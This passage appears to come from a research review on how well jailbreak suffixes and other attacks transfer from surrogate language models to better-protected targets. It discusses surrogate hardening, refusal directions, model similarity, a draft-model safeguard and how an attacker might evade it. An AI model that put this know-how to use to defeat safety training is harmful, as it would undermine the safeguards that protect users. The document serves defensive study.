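The belief that jailbreaks transfer easily between language models comes largely from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models, to find suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They then tried the suffixes on other open models and on commercial ones. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, report success rates of over 85% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and over 45% against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1. Claude 2 seemed more resistant.

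Vicuna and Guanaco had no preference optimisation, so they were at most lightly hardened. Finding out whether that light hardening mattered would require comparing them with more heavily hardened surrogates.

### Thirteen chat models

Meade and colleagues made that comparison in the jailbreak-suffix study mentioned earlier, published in final form in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They tested 13 open-weight chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six had safety training with RLHF or DPO (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). The other seven (two Vicuna models, two Guanaco models, Koala, MPT and OpenChat) had fine-tuning but no preference optimisation for safety.

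The researchers prepared three suffixes on each surrogate with the 2023 search method, allowing up to 24 hours for each. Every suffix had to work on the same 25 harmful requests. A separate classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The scores below are percentage-point increases in the share of harmful answers, each based on only 75 answers.

They first repeated the 2023 experiment with its original surrogates. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on any of the six preference-optimised models. The suffixes worked only sometimes on fine-tuned models outside the surrogate group. Two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred inconsistently and did particularly badly against the preference-optimised models.

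The 2023 results held up when Meade and colleagues copied the original set-up more closely, including its looser test of success. Their best suffix worked on MPT 88% of the time, compared with 65% in the original, but it never worked on the smaller Llama 2 model. They conclude that the two studies disagree mainly because theirs tested a wider range of targets.

OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-3.5, yet suffixes prepared jointly on four Vicuna and Guanaco models raised that model's share of harmful answers by 47 percentage points. The same suffixes raised GPT-4's share by about one point. Meade and colleagues put little weight on either figure, because a company can patch its model or filter its inputs without telling anyone. Still, the GPT-3.5 result is a reason to doubt that preference optimisation always prevents transfer.

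### The full set of pairings

The study's appendix gives a score for every pairing of surrogate and target. Every model except MPT serves as a surrogate, and the table shows nine of these twelve. The two right-hand columns are plain averages of the appendix scores, excluding each surrogate's score against itself.

| Surrogate | Success on itself | Transfer to fine-tuned models | Transfer to preference-optimised models |
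|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned only* | | | |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 54.7 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 53.3 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Koala-7B | 40.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| *Preference-optimised* | | | |
| Gemma-7B | 44.0 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Starling-7B-α | 40.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Starling-7B-β | 32.0 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 29.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

*Rise in harmful answers, in percentage points.*

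Attacks from fine-tuned surrogates almost never worked on preference-optimised models. Of the 36 such surrogate-target pairs, only one scored above 4 points. In that pair, suffixes from OpenChat raised harmful answers from Starling-α by 55 points. The two models use the same prompt format, which suggests that they are related, but the same suffixes had no effect on Starling-β.

Using a preference-optimised surrogate seldom helped against these targets either. Of the 30 pairings of two different preference-optimised models, 23 scored zero. The two Llama 2 models differ mainly in size, yet suffixes from one never worked on the other. Suffixes from the smaller Gemma model raised the larger one's rate of harmful answers by 13 points, but those from the larger had no effect on the smaller. Suffixes from Starling-β raised the rate for Starling-α by 48 points, but again had no effect in the reverse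 direction.

This differs from the classifier experiments, where a hardened surrogate consistently worked better against a hardened target. Refusal training apparently doesn't give language models a shared weakness as adversarial training does for classifiers, or at least this attack doesn't exploit it.

The column for fine-tuned targets is more surprising. The best surrogate against them was Starling-β, a preference-optimised model, at 25 points. Part of its lead comes from attacks on OpenChat, which is probably related to it, but it also did better on both Vicuna models than any fine-tuned surrogate from outside the Vicuna family. It was also the best of the nine surrogates against GPT-3.5, at 28 points. On 25 further requests not used to prepare the suffixes, Starling-β, Guanaco-7B and OpenChat were still the top three, in that order.

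Llama2-7B was close to useless as a surrogate against every kind of target. The preference-optimised models therefore include both the best and the worst surrogate in the study. Whether a model has had preference optimisation is evidently a poor guide to how well attacks prepared on it will transfer.

### Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks

The two groups differ more clearly as targets. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 2% to 20% of requests on average across five safety benchmarks, compared with 0% to 3% for the preference-optimised models. Some of the fine-tuned models therefore look about as safe as the preference-optimised ones until someone attacks them.

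Meade and colleagues examined this gap with models that they trained themselves. They started from the plain Llama2-7B base model and fine-tuned it in several ways:

- **DistilLlama2** learned to imitate the answers of the released Llama2-7B chat model.
- **Saferpaca**, the lightly hardened model described earlier, learned from instructions that included some safety demonstrations.
- **SelfAlign** learned from examples that a base model had generated under a few written guidelines.

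DistilLlama2 gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests and SelfAlign to 4.8%, with Saferpaca in between. Within 100 steps of the search, the attack suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points in all three models, while the rate stayed at zero for the released Llama2-7B chat model and Starling-β.

These comparisons are more informative than most of those in the study, because the released Llama2-7B chat model comes from the same base model and is the same size. The most striking case is DistilLlama2, which learned its teacher's refusals almost perfectly but picked up little of its teacher's resistance. According to the main text, the Saferpaca data contains a few hundred safety demonstrations, but the appendix states that the researchers used a version with 2,000, so even a fairly large number of refusals gave little protection.

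The one properly matched pair in the study is evidence against crediting preference optimisation for the difference. The researchers trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by imitation and another with DPO, on the same dataset. The DPO copy refused plain requests more reliably, giving harmful answers to 2.8% of them compared with 8.3% for the other copy. But attacks succeeded against it just as fast and about as often. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. The resistance of the released models could equally come from the scale of their safety training, or from the extensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to break a model) that several of them went through.

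The published results don't show how well either copy worked as a surrogate. Comparing the two would have been the closest thing in the study to a controlled test of partial hardening.

Suffixes found on fine-tuned models also carried over well to new requests. Those prepared on Vicuna-7B raised its rate of harmful answers by 65 points on the 25 original requests and by 80 points on 25 new ones. They also worked on benchmarks about quite different subjects, such as hate speech. An attacker can therefore find reusable suffixes on an easily attacked model, though few of them work on better-protected models.

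### Reports that stronger surrogates are better

Two papers that introduce new attacks report more success with better-aligned surrogates. In *CCJA*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that success fell by no more than 5% when they moved attacks from strongly aligned models to weaker ones, but typically by about 20% in the other direction. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained attacking models against one chat model at a time. Those trained against the two stronger models generalised better than the one trained against the weakest.

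The asymmetry in the first paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions involve different targets. Almost any attack does better against a weakly aligned model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the starting text for their search worked 84% of the time on Vicuna-7B before any optimisation, compared with 16% on the Llama 2 chat model. An attack developed on Llama 2 could therefore work almost as well on Vicuna even if Llama 2 were not a good surrogate. It is more useful to compare attacks from different surrogates on the same target.

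The second paper, by He and colleagues, allows that comparison. It reports that attacks trained against the weakest model averaged 42% success on other models, while those trained against the two stronger models averaged 69% to 72%. But only the averages for the stronger models include the weakest model as a target, and it is easy to attack. On the same target, the advantage of training against a stronger model shrinks to between 8 and 16 percentage points.

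That is still an advantage, though not quite for a transfer attack in the strict sense. These attacking models converse with the target and adapt to its replies, so a strategy carries over rather than a fixed input.

It is still unclear why Zhou and colleagues could use Llama 2 as a surrogate when Meade and colleagues got almost nothing from it. Part of the reason is probably that Zhou and colleagues prepared a separate attack for each request, which is much easier than finding one suffix for 25 requests. An attacker who seldom succeeds on the surrogate has little to transfer, and Zhou and colleagues' version of the 2023 search method succeeded directly on the Llama 2 chat model 65% of the time, compared with 29% for Meade and colleagues.

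### Draft models as a safeguard

If attacks on well-protected models usually work on weak ones too, a defender can use a weak model to detect them. Cai and colleagues built such a safeguard, in which a very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to each prompt and a safety classifier reads the prompt together with each answer. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. The quality of the drafts hardly matters because nobody sees them.

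To test whether this could work, Cai and colleagues prepared jailbreaks on three large chat models and tried them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, and sampling more answers from the small model barely raised them. But the alarm doesn't depend on every jailbreak transferring every time. Many of the jailbreaks led to at least a few unsafe drafts, while harmless prompts almost never led to any.

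The safeguard let through 32% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction varied widely by attack. It was 57% for suffixes found with the 2023 search method but only about 8% for AutoDAN, which produces more natural text. The safeguard also let through an average of 17% fewer jailbreaks than a classifier that waits for the large model's full answer, but this difference varied so much between settings that the safeguard can't be relied on to do better. Its speed is a clearer advantage over that classifier, as it took 97% less time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, about the same as the other two arrangements.

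The experiment is incomplete evidence about transfer. A jailbreak still contains the harmful request, and a small model with little refusal training might answer that request without any jailbreak. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts, not with the same harmful requests in plain words, so some of the unsafe drafts may show only that the small model seldom refuses. The safeguard also counts a refusal by the draft model as a warning sign, which is sensible for a defender but means that it can detect an attack that has not transferred.

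An attacker who knew about the safeguard could look for prompts that work on the large model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models split text into different units.

### Two opposing pressures

The findings so far suggest that weak hardening makes it easier to find an attack that works on the surrogate, but with strong hardening, the attack has to overcome real refusals. A short calculation shows when a partly hardened surrogate would be best.

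Let $S(h)$ be the chance that the attacker finds a working attack on a surrogate with hardening level $h$, and let $Q(h)$ be the chance that such an attack also works on the target. If the attacker throws away attacks that fail on the surrogate, the overall success rate is

$$T(h)=S(h)\,Q(h)$$

As hardening increases, $S$ falls and $Q$ may rise. Their product grows as long as $Q$ rises by a larger proportion than $S$ falls, and shrinks after that. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a hardened target. It includes a second attacker with more time or a better search method, who still succeeds fairly often on strongly hardened surrogates.

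| Hardening level | $Q$: works on the target | $S$, ordinary attacker | $T$, ordinary attacker | $S$, stronger attacker | $T$, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 95% | 19% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | **20%** | 85% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 10% | 6% | 70% | **42%** |

*Invented figures. Bold marks each attacker's best result.*

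For the ordinary attacker, moving from level 0 to level 1 makes an attack that succeeds on the surrogate four times as likely to work on the target ($Q$), while successes on the surrogate ($S$) fall by only a fifth. Between levels 3 and 4, $Q$ grows by a fifth while $S$ drops by two thirds, so the best surrogate is at an intermediate level. The stronger attacker loses so few successes on hardened surrogates that the most hardened one is best.

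The best surrogate also depends on the target. If the target hardly ever refused, $Q$ would be high at every level of surrogate hardening. The product would then fall steadily with $S$, and the least hardened surrogate would be the best. A peak is therefore one of several possible outcomes, and it should move towards stronger hardening as attack methods improve.

This might reconcile the conflicting reports. Meade and colleagues would be like the ordinary attacker, whose attacks fail on strongly hardened surrogates before transfer can be tested, while the newer papers use better attacks and so gain from harder surrogates. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of attack on the same series of surrogates.

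There is also some evidence, from one attack, against the assumption that $Q$ rises with hardening. Llama2-7B refused every plain request in the benchmarks, but the suffixes that overcame its refusals never worked on Llama2-13B, its closest relative. They may have exploited a quirk of Llama2-7B instead of weakening refusal in a way that other models share.

The formula also leaves out attacks that fail on the surrogate but work on the target, and these are not always rare. In Meade and colleagues' results, suffixes from Starling-β produced 24 harmful answers out of 75 on Starling-β and 36 out of 75 on Starling-α. So in at least 12 cases a suffix failed on Starling-β but worked on Starling-α, and an attacker who discarded failures would have missed these attacks.

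### Differences other than hardening

None of these comparisons shows that partly hardened language models are the best surrogates. Besides refusal training, the models differ in family, size, training data and general ability, any of which could affect transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends partly on how similarly two models represent text internally, which may have little to do with how hardened either one is.

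The 13-model study shows how easily the choice of models could mislead. Suppose fine-tuned models count as lightly hardened, the Starling models as moderately hardened and the Llama 2 models as strongly hardened, and one model is chosen from each group. Vicuna-7B, Starling-β and Llama2-7B give average transfer to fine-tuned targets of 7, 25 and 1 points, which looks like a sharp peak in the middle. Guanaco-7B, Starling-α and Llama2-13B give 16, 9 and 4 points, a steady decline.

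Even the ordering of the groups is debatable. OpenChat's answers to plain requests are slightly safer (2.2% harmful) than those of the preference-optimised Starling-α (2.9%), and DistilLlama2's (0.2%) are safer than those of either Starling model. Gemma-2B had preference optimisation but is easier to attack directly than Koala and Vicuna-13B, which had none, so it is less hardened by that measure.

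Chance adds to the problem, because with three suffixes per surrogate, one lucky search can change an average considerably. When Meade and colleagues prepared suffixes on both Llama 2 models at once, two of the three had no effect on either model, and the third accounted for the whole score. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two surrogates could easily come from such variation.

The models are also old. All 13 came out by 2024, and refusal training has changed since then. Newer attack papers include more recent models, but each uses only a handful of surrogates and doesn't measure hardening beyond a general judgement of which surrogates are more strongly aligned.

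## Experiments on the internals and training of language models

Comparing released language models can't isolate the effect of refusal training on a surrogate, because the models differ in too many other ways. Experiments that examine a model's internals, or retrain it and repeat the test, can provide more specific evidence. They suggest that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it strongly suppresses the internal signal behind refusal, and if the surrogate and the target represent text in similar ways. None of them varies the amount of refusal training and then measures transfer, so they provide only indirect evidence about partial hardening.

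### The refusal direction

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used activations to study why some jailbreak suffixes also work on requests they were not made for.

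Their measures all depend on the refusal direction $v$. At a given layer, this is the average activation on $n$ harmful prompts minus the average on $m$ harmless ones, taken at the last token:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that adding this vector to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. Write $a_i$ for the activation on harmful request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ for the activation on the same request followed by suffix $j$. The three measures are:

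- Refusal connectivity, $s_i=\langle a_i,v\rangle$, is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before the attacker adds anything.
- Suffix push, $\Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},v\rangle$, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift, $\delta_{ij}=\|(a_{ij}-p(a_{ij}))-(a_i-p(a_i))\|$, is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. Here $p(a)=\frac{\langle a,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}v$ is the part of an activation that lies along $v$.

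Suppose activations had only two dimensions and $v$ were $(1,0)$. If a suffix moved an activation from $(3,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the request's refusal connectivity would be 3, the suffix push 2 and the orthogonal shift 1.

### What predicts success on other requests

Ball and colleagues tested four chat models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna-13B and Llama2-7B. For each model, they used the 2023 search method to prepare 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in all. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not prepared for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time in a separate check.

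The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each measure relates to the odds of a successful jailbreak, accounting for the fact that some requests and some suffixes succeed more often overall. The table shows the change in log-odds when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The last column is for suffixes that Llama 3.2 produced and the researchers tried on Qwen.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
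|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

*All figures are statistically significant except the −0.18.*

Suffix push has the largest effect in three of the four models. When the other measures are average, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, whose sign varies between models. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one accounts for less than 5% of the variation in success in every model.

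A correlation between push and success is partly expected, because a model that is about to comply will probably show a weak refusal signal, whatever made it comply. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The best of six settings raised success on a set of 20 requests from 1.4% of combinations to 2.1%, while two other settings lowered it to about 1%. This is some evidence that push contributes to success, but the gain is small and comes from the best of several attempts.

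Most of these results are about transfer between requests on a single model. They show what makes a suffix work on many requests, but they don't show that it will work on another model.

### Transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which they consider the more aligned model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. So few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no reliable relationships for transfer in that direction.

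This may not support using a more hardened surrogate because, like the asymmetry reported by Zhou and colleagues, it compares results on different targets. Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes.

### What a weak refusal direction would predict

The results on suffix push suggest why light hardening could improve a surrogate, though nobody appears to have tested this inference.

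Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's activation along the refusal direction exceeds some threshold $c$. A suffix must then push a request with connectivity $s$ down by at least $s-c$ to succeed. A search that stops at its first success has no reason to push much further. If a fraction $\rho$ of the push carries over to the target, and the target needs a push of $G$, the attack transfers when

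$$\rho\,(s-c)\ge G$$

Suppose the threshold is 1 and half of any push transfers to the target. On a surrogate with a weak refusal direction, where a harmful request has a connectivity of 1.5, the search needs a push of only 0.5, and 0.25 reaches the target. On a more hardened surrogate, where the connectivity is 5, the search needs a push of 4, and 2 reaches the target. If the target needs a push of 1.5, only the second attack works.

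If this argument is right, an attack prepared on a surrogate that barely refuses should be easy to find but seldom transfer. With more hardening, the search would have to find larger pushes, until the surrogate became so resistant that the search usually failed. Transfer would therefore rise and then fall as hardening increased, as it does for the ordinary attacker in the previous section's calculation.

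The Vicuna figures fit the first half of this. Vicuna is the least hardened of the four models and already answers some harmful requests without a suffix. It is also the only one in which the request matters more than the push. A suffix that succeeds on Vicuna may therefore have needed to change the model's behavior only slightly.

The argument could fail if the fraction $\rho$ falls as hardening increases, which may happen if attacks on strongly hardened models have to exploit quirks of those models. Llama2-7B's suffixes failed on Llama2-13B, which suggests this possibility. Suffix push also grows with the length of $v$ as well as with the movement of the activation, so comparing pushes between models would require a common scale.

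Two papers on attackers that converse with their targets support the idea that a harder surrogate forces an attacker to find more general methods. *PsychJail* (2026) trained attackers to persuade a model over several turns, and those trained against Gemma-2-9B, a relatively robust model, transferred better. The paper's explanation is that model-specific shortcuts stop working when the model is harder to persuade. He et al. reported a similar advantage for stronger models, and also found that training against two models at once substantially improved transfer to other families. The variety of surrogates may therefore explain part of the effect that the argument above attributes to hardening. Both papers compare released models, so neither isolates the effect of refusal training.

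The argument also assumes that refusal works in a similar way in different models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) supports this. It translated one model's refusal direction into another model's internal coordinates and removed it there. In three pairs of models, whichever model the direction came from, this made the other model answer harmful requests much as removing its own refusal direction did. One pair was Mistral, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a quite different architecture. Removing Mamba's translated direction from Mistral made Mistral answer unsafely 60% of the time, compared with 27% for a random direction.

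These experiments edited the second model directly, but someone attacking a hidden target can only send it text. The same text may affect two models to very different degrees, even if refusal has a similar structure in both.

### Likeness to the target

Angell and colleagues offer a different explanation, that transfer depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten answers to each input from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

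A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate is its average score over the ten answers. Its success on the target is the highest of the ten scores, so one harmful answer is enough for it to succeed. Using the highest score makes sense for measuring risk, but it gives higher success rates than in studies that sample a single answer.

To measure likeness, the researchers gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of links between prompts and their neighbours in the two models, the similarity is

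$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

A value of 1 means that both models have the same neighbours for every prompt. If the models share 50 of 100 neighbours on average, the value is $50/150$, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, refusal should have little effect on the measure.

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Strength was never a poor predictor for pairs of very similar models, and it was also a good predictor for some dissimilar pairs. It predicted success better among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results show how accurately an attacker could pick out the jailbreaks that will transfer, which is not quite the same as how many will transfer.

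A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate can also be a poor guide to transfer when an attacker optimises for it. *JailBound* (2026) compared two sets of prompts prepared on a Qwen 2.5 surrogate, one of them fitted as closely as possible to that model. The closely fitted prompts did worse on every target, probably because they were overfitted to the surrogate. On the smallest Llama 3.2 model, for example, they succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the others. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Angell and colleagues measured the strength of existing jailbreaks that nobody had fitted to the surrogate.

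### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues then changed how similar the models were. They trained a surrogate to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the surrogate's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 refusals it had written. They never asked the target a harmful question during this training.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families. The similarity between Gemma-2 27B and a Qwen 2.5 surrogate rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 out of 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change happened early in training. Imitation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, probably because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

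Transfer improved in all three pairs, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new ones prepared on the retrained surrogate, at every level of strength the researchers tried. The main text shows these gains only as charts, so their size is harder to state than the gain in similarity. The curves for transfer and similarity did not match closely during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

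The improvement is unlikely to come from the training weakening the surrogate alone, though the training may have weakened it. Meade and colleagues found that imitating refusals teaches a model to decline plain requests but gives it little resistance to attacks, so mixing in refusals may not have preserved all of the original hardening. But if the surrogate became easier to jailbreak, more jailbreaks would count as strong on it, including mediocre ones, and this would tend to lower the strong group's average success on the target.

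Similarity between the surrogate and the target is therefore a serious alternative to hardening as an explanation for any peak in transfer. Refusal training changes a model's representations as well as its willingness to answer, so a partly hardened surrogate might do best because it is closest to the target, much as gradient similarity helps attacks transfer between classifiers. Different training data or a different base model could produce the same advantage without any change in hardening.

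Testing targets hardened to different degrees would help distinguish the two explanations. If similarity is responsible, a lightly hardened target should be most vulnerable to attacks from lightly hardened surrogates, and a strongly hardened target to attacks from strongly hardened ones. If partial hardening itself helps, the best surrogates should be hardened to roughly the same degree whatever the target. Researchers could also measure each surrogate's similarity to the target on harmless prompts and check whether hardening still predicts transfer among equally similar surrogates.

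### Models with identical training

Even models with the same training recipe can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three training runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models.

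The safety training combined imitation with DPO and, unlike simpler refusal training, included some jailbreaks. Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected for the noise of sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A reliable jailbreak is also reliable on the other model | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two jailbreak templates is reversed |
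|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

*All the models had the same safety training. A reliable jailbreak gets past refusal at least nine times in ten.*

Repeating pretraining with a new seed changed the model's weaknesses far more than repeating safety training. Changing the dataset as well made little further difference. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The gap between runs also appeared in smaller models and in human judgements of answers from four of the models.

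The differences affect which jailbreaks work best more than whether jailbreaks transfer. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another training run with the same dataset, where they got past refusal only about 7% less often. However, these were existing jailbreaks not fitted to either model, and suffixes from an automated search might transfer less well.

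### Refusal inside identically trained models

Chang and colleagues examined the refusal direction in 12 models, which they made by repeating safety training four times on each of three pretraining runs that used the same dataset. The directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, but this was mostly a difference in coordinates. After the researchers rotated one run's direction to fit another run's activations, removing it from the second run's model increased harmful answers about 90% as much, on average, as removing that model's own direction. The experiments on Mamba and Mistral showed the same pattern, but Chang's models are much more alike than those two.

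They then changed how strongly prompts activated the refusal direction. Lowering the activation by two standard deviations on every prompt raised one model's average rate of non-refusal from 48% to 74%, and raising it by the same amount lowered the rate to 21%. This adjustment comes close to a classifier's training budget, because a researcher can vary it smoothly without changing anything else in the model. Nobody appears to have used it to compare surrogates.

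In another experiment, the researchers replaced a model's refusal activation on each prompt with that of a model from a different run. This closed about half of the gap between the two models' patterns of weakness. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the patterns moved further apart. The refusal direction therefore affects which jailbreaks succeed, but about half of the difference between runs in these models has other causes. An explanation of transfer based only on suffix push would probably be incomplete in the same way.

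### Changing the safety data

Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the imitation stage with an equal number from other public datasets. They kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts at 52,123 and left the DPO stage unchanged. They had predicted that a model's pretraining run would still matter more than its safety data.

Two models from the same run with different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, compared with 0.81 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The content of the refusals and the prompts they answer can evidently matter more than how the base model turned out.

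Nearly all of this effect came from one source of test prompts, WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those the researchers had removed. The correlation between the two versions was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on a separate set of human-written jailbreaks. The latter was slightly higher than the 0.773 for different runs with the same safety data. So the safety data mattered most for jailbreaks that resembled the removed examples. The test covered only one alternative set of safety data, and the main comparison used three base models pretrained on a single dataset.

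The replacement also changed how often jailbreaks worked. The automatic judge labeled about 25% of answers as non-refusals with the new data and 49% with the old. This probably overstates the gap, because the judge often mislabels refusals as compliance. Rough corrections based on the researchers' human checks bring the figures to about 20% and 26%. Even so, two models trained on the same number of refusals can have quite different weaknesses, so that number is a poor measure for ranking surrogates by how hardened they are.

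### One model for each level of hardening

These findings suggest that an experiment that trains only one surrogate at each level of hardening could find a peak by chance. Suppose five surrogates, three of them at intermediate levels of hardening, are equally good and their measured success rates differ only by chance. Each is equally likely to score highest, so an intermediate surrogate will look best 60% of the time even though the level of hardening has no effect.

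The effect of chance depends on the experiment's design. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the average non-refusal rate of a single model had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points as an estimate for its pretraining dataset. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. When the researchers picked one model from each of two datasets, they ranked the datasets wrongly 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each. Transfer rates could vary more, since they also depend on how well the search for an attack happens to go.

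Training every level from a single base model removes much of this noise, because the levels share a pretraining run. But the result may hold only for that run, and repeating the safety training wouldn't show whether it does. In the same study, the standard error was 2.9 points with four rounds of safety training on one base model, and 2.0 with one round on each of three base models. It would therefore be better to train several base models to every level of hardening and compare the levels within each base model. The safety data should come from the same sources throughout, so that the effect of the amount of refusal training isn't confused with the effect of its content.

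The earlier comparisons of released models have little protection against any of this, because each model comes from a single pretraining run.

### Intermediate states

Partly hardened language models sometimes behave differently from both unhardened and more fully hardened ones. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six open models with different amounts of alignment training. A model with no safety training tended to give harmful answers without acknowledging any problem. Two partly aligned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta, often pointed out that a request was problematic but answered it anyway. The researchers called this an "intermediate state".

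They noticed the behaviour while reading the models' answers and illustrated it with a case study, so it is unclear how common it is. They also suspected that it was linked to how these two models' safety scores changed over five rounds of adversarial conversation. The two models' scores fell and then recovered, while those of the other four fell steadily. This change happens during a conversation and is unrelated to any rise and fall in transfer as a surrogate becomes more hardened.

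The researchers retrained Zephyr with DPO, adding 3,808 safety examples to about 62,000 others. Its scores were then higher than before and fell steadily, as they did in the more aligned models. The retrained model also refused 16% of harmless test prompts, up from 2.8%. So a fairly small amount of safety data was enough to move the model out of the intermediate state.

The study measured how models behave when attacked directly, and did not test whether attacks prepared on them transfer. It does complicate the argument about weak refusal directions, because light refusal training need not mean a weak refusal direction. A model that recognises a harmful request and still complies might have a clear refusal direction that does little to make it refuse. Researchers also disagree about whether the direction already exists before refusal training begins, as Chang and colleagues note in their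 review of earlier work.

The nearest thing to evidence about attacks prepared on intermediate states comes from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) found that intermediate states between an undefended model and its defended version can help an attack on the final version. Most of that work concerns versions of a single model. Some attacks also transferred to a separately released, defended model of the same family, but none did from surrogate models in other families. Similarity between the surrogate and the target would explain this pattern at least as well as partial hardening would.

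As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary the amount of refusal training and measure how well the resulting attacks transfer to other models. Zephyr and its retrained version differ mainly in a few thousand safety examples, so a small first test would be to use each as a surrogate and compare how well the attacks transfer to the same targets. Chang and colleagues started from public base models, did several runs per dataset, and have released their code. Training those base models on increasing amounts of the same safety data would produce a graded series of models like those classifier researchers have had since 2021.

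## What the evidence means for releasing model weights

A developer releasing a language model's weights can first give the model no refusal training, a little, or a lot. If language models behaved like image classifiers, light refusal training might make the model most useful as a surrogate for developing attacks on other systems. Light training still wouldn't necessarily be the worst choice, because helping such attacks is only one of the risks of a release, and probably not the largest.

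### Direct misuse, safeguard removal and surrogate risk

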